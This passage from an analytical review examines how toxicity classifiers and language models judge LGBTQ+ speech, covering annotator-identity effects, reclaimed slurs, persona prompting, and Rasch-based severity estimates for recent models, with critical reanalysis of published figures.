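The last row is calculated from the share of toxic posts in the whole dataset. It shows that a program that never flagged anything would have done better on LGBTQ+ posts than Perspective, Llama Guard and the original Llama 3.1.

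Fine-tuning improved accuracy on LGBTQ+ posts by 18.2 percentage points, the largest gain for any of the eight groups. The published percentages imply that the test included only 66 LGBTQ+ posts, so the gain amounts to 12 posts. The fine-tuned model got one more of these posts right than GPT-4o, which had no special training. Part of the gain may also come from the model learning that most LGBTQ+ posts in this dataset are harmless, which would not help on a more hostile forum.

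The researchers repeated the training with other labels to see whether it mattered whose labels the model learned from. Accuracy on all posts was 75.2% with in-group labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of both groups and 72.3% with out-group labels. The test had 669 posts, so the first two results differ by about two posts, and the in-group and out-group results differ by about 19.

Suvarna and colleagues suggest that in-group labels are more reliable. But the test labels also came from in-group annotators, which gives the model trained on in-group labels an advantage. A test with out-group labels might have favoured the model trained on out-group labels. More surprisingly, training on out-group labels still raised accuracy by 8 points over the original model, so most of what the model needed to learn was common to both groups.

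### Harmless speech with a high score

People who complain that moderation tools penalise LGBTQ+ people often cite a finding by Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021). As Dorn and colleagues recount it, Perspective gave tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* higher toxicity scores than tweets by white nationalists. The result is now old and covers only one tool. The two groups' tweets also differ in more than their targets. Drag queens often trade mock insults and white nationalists can write politely, so a rudeness score is a poor measure of hatred for either group, whoever labelled the training data.

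Goyal and colleagues' classifiers give more direct evidence that labels matter. The researchers calculated an AUC for individual identity terms by comparing harmless sentences that contain the term with toxic sentences that don't. The AUC falls when a classifier rates a harmless sentence containing "gay" as more toxic than an insult without the word.

The classifier trained on the control group's labels had trouble with "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". Labels from LGBTQ annotators improved the results for all four terms, though only slightly for "gay". Labels from African American annotators improved the result for "muslim" but worsened those for "gay" and "queer".

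The effect also appears in individual comments. One writer supported "the LGBT cause" and objected "to the notion that gay marriage is a sin". The control classifier gave this comment a toxicity score of 0.520, and the LGBTQ classifier gave it 0.115. A website that removes comments scoring 0.5 or higher would delete this one only if it used the control classifier.

Training on the LGBTQ group's labels could also make a classifier less accurate. Another writer asked how "homosexuals" show a failure to love God by doing what is natural for them. The comment appears to defend gay people, yet the LGBTQ classifier gave it a toxicity score of 0.733, compared with 0.385 from the control classifier. The LGBTQ group had rated some hostile comments containing the word "homosexual" as toxic, and the classifier may have learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Both comments are among those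 on which the two classifiers differed most, so they do not show how often either error occurs.

### Reclaimed slurs and the author's identity

Dorn and colleagues used QueerReclaimLex, their dataset of tweets with interchangeable slurs, to test two toxicity classifiers (Perspective and Detoxify) and three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, all now several generations old). They tested the language models with three prompts. The first contained a definition of harm and the post, the second added whether the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and the third also included four worked examples with explanations.

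The paper reports that, when given only the post and the definition, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the harmful posts by in-group authors (a recall of 0.97), but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful according to annotators (a precision of 0.18). About 15.5% of these posts were harmful, so flagging every post would have produced a precision of 0.155, only slightly lower than GPT-3.5's.

Dorn and colleagues conclude that language models did worst when a post clearly came from an in-group member, for example because it referred to the group as "us". They base this on F1 scores, which never exceeded 0.24 for these posts. But F1 falls when harmful posts are rare, even if a model's error rates on harmful and harmless posts stay the same. The published figures imply that only 15 of the 464 posts with clear signs of an in-group author were harmful.

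The share of harmless posts that a model wrongly flags does not have this problem. The table shows estimates of this share based on the published precision and recall, and rounding makes each one uncertain by up to several points.

| Model and information provided | All posts, in-group author | Posts with clear signs of an in-group author |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, post only | 81% | 59% |
| LLaMA 2, post only | 71% | 45% |
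| Mistral, post only | 38% | 28% |
| LLaMA 2, with author's identity and examples | 22% | 15% |

The error rates are still very high, but every model wrongly flagged a smaller share of the posts that clearly came from the in-group. Either the models made some use of the signs that the author belonged to the in-group, or these posts were milder in other ways. The last row is also more encouraging than the paper's conclusion, because identity and worked examples together reduced LLaMA 2's wrongful flags by more than two thirds, although it then found 78% of harmful posts instead of 90%. Identity alone hardly helped, so most of the reduction came from the examples.

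The choice of slur affected the language models' harm scores more than the annotators' labels. When the models saw only the post and the definition, the slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The slur's effect on the models' scores shrank as the researchers added information.

These rates don't describe social media in general, because the dataset consists of cases that one classifier, Detoxify, had misclassified. A platform would also have to know or guess an author's orientation to give it to a model, and many users would have good reason to object.

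Chance and colleagues compared Perspective with in-group annotators on 100 real posts for each of three slurs. For each post, they took Perspective's "identity attack" score, from 0 to 1, and the share of annotators who would report the post as hate speech. They then averaged the absolute differences between the two. If Perspective scores a post 0.7 and two of six annotators would report it, the difference is 0.7 − 0.33 = 0.37.

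| Slur | Average difference, in-group author | Average difference, out-group author |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-gay slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Slur for Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Slur for women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective scores only the text, so a post gets the same score whoever wrote it. For the slur for Black people, that score is much closer to the annotators' answers when the author is not Black than when the author is. For the anti-gay slur, the score doesn't match the answers well for either in-group or outside authors, and the correlation was the weakest of the three slurs. The largest errors included posts in which the anti-gay slur meant "cigarette".

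Small panels account for some of the difference. If 30% of a large community would report a post, the share in a random panel of six would differ from that figure by about 0.15 on average. Even a perfect predictor would therefore be off by about 0.15 on average, roughly half of Perspective's average difference for the anti-gay slur. The comparison also treats Perspective's score as the probability that people would want a post reported, which is not what it measures. And a platform has to set a threshold before a high score leads to removal, so the finding that Perspective fits these annotators poorly is better supported than the researchers' suggestion that it is probably suppressing LGBTQ+ speech.

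### Telling a model who it is

If a language model could imitate a gay or transgender annotator, researchers could obtain in-group labels without recruiting anyone. Giorgi and colleagues tested this idea on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They gave a model each annotator's age, gender, race, sexuality and other characteristics, and asked it to label the posts that person had labeled. This produced a model label for each of the roughly 136,000 human labels.

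The study tested four small open models, all now old, and focused on Solar because its answers changed most when it was given a profile. Even so, on posts that had divided the annotators, Solar's answers with and without profiles largely matched (kappa = 0.72). The profiles had less effect with two other versions of the prompt, including one that listed fewer characteristics.

The researchers repeated their comparison of annotator groups and target groups. Among people, 900 of 1,950 combinations (46%) showed a statistically significant difference between annotators with and without a given characteristic. Among Solar's imitations, only 65 did (3.3%). The figure for people may be too high because the method counts pairs of labels, but the same method was used for the model, and the contrast is very large.

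Solar's differences also had little relation to the real ones. In 36 combinations, both the people and their imitations differed significantly from everyone else. If the model had captured the groups' views, groups that were more severe in reality should also have been more severe in imitation. The correlation was slightly negative and close to zero, at −0.105. For the other three models, it ranged from −0.137 to 0.108.

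The profiles did have strong effects in a few cases. When Solar's labels for comments about men differed between profiles, a gay profile produced the more hateful label about 95% of the time, and a straight profile produced the less hateful one about as often. The model matched people in at least one respect, since male profiles, like male annotators, led to more hateful labels for comments about gay people.

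Earlier studies of such prompts had mixed results. Giorgi and colleagues cite Beck and colleagues (2024), who found that demographic profiles can improve a model's performance on subjective tasks, and Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that models' opinions differed substantially from those of many demographic groups even when the models were instructed to answer as members of those groups. These results fit the research on human annotators, in which a demographic profile predicted an individual's labels poorly, so a model that perfectly imitated the average gay annotator would still miss most of the disagreement among gay annotators.

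When a model is given no profile, its labels may be closer to one group's than to another's. Pofcher and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o mini matched 59.6% of Democrats' labels, 58.6% of Independents' and 55.2% of Republicans'. Llama 3 and Mistral showed similar gaps. The researchers concluded that the models' biases were closer to those of Democrats and Independents.

That result concerns models that are now outdated, and inconsistent labeling may also help explain it. Republicans agreed with one another less (kappa 0.368) than Democrats (0.446) or Independents (0.500) did, and any model will match inconsistent labels less often. But inconsistency cannot explain the whole result, because the models matched Democrats slightly better than the more consistent Independents.

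### How severe are newer models?

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer the same ten questions as the people who labelled the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from people's answers, then used the Rasch model to estimate each language model's threshold for giving an answer that indicates hatefulness.

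All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human annotator, so they rated comments as hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to the human median, at −0.18, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at −0.49, while the older Llama 3.3 was at −1.27. If an annotator with a threshold of zero were equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, GPT-5.4 would choose the one that rates the comment as more hateful 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 62% and Llama 3.3 78%. Across a wider set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to have higher thresholds, with a correlation of 0.52.

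All nine models were especially likely to say that a comment was hate speech, but they were generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. After reading examples, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models answer the specific questions literally but call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near the name of a group. If so, a researcher who asks only "Is this hate speech?" is using the question on which models distinguish least well between comments, and the models could easily mislabel an angry defence of gay people as hate speech.

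To compare target groups, the researchers used 5,990 comments for which at least 75% of annotators had agreed on a single target. They subtracted another term, βⱼₘ, from the right side of the Rasch model to adjust model *j*'s general threshold, αⱼ, for comments that target group *m*. They report this adjustment as *e*^β. A value above 1 means that the model is less likely to rate comments targeting that group as hateful than its general threshold would predict.

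For comments targeting gay people, the value was above 1 for most models, and most of these results were statistically significant. All nine values were below 1 for comments targeting Muslims, as were most of the values for comments targeting Jewish people. The models therefore tended to rate hostility towards gay people relatively leniently and hostility towards Muslims relatively severely.

A model can be more lenient about comments targeting gay people than about other comments and still flag more of them than most people would. A value of 1.2 would correspond to a β of 0.18. This would cancel out GPT-5.4's low general threshold, making the model about as severe as an annotator with a threshold of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 would still be more severe than that annotator, with a combined threshold of −0.31.

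It is also unclear whether this leniency is a fault. The hatefulness scores come from all the corpus's annotators, most of whom are straight, and male annotators were much more likely than others to see hate in comments about gay people. If straight annotators overstated the hatefulness of these comments, a model with a higher threshold might be closer to gay annotators' judgement; otherwise, the model is missing hostility. Researchers could find out by re-estimating the scores using only labels from the corpus's roughly one thousand gay and bisexual annotators, then comparing the models with the new scores.

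The prompt also affects the estimates. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, most models became less likely to choose the more hateful of two answers. The change was statistically significant for four models, whose odds of doing so fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. The adjustments for target groups come from one order of questions and one answer per comment, so they might change with a different prompt.

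Using several language models does not replace a varied group of annotators. On the hate speech question, the nine models agreed with one another more than people did on the same 70 comments (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.861 versus 0.662). If nine models share a low threshold and label in similar ways, they would produce a clear majority label that reflects little of the disagreement among people.
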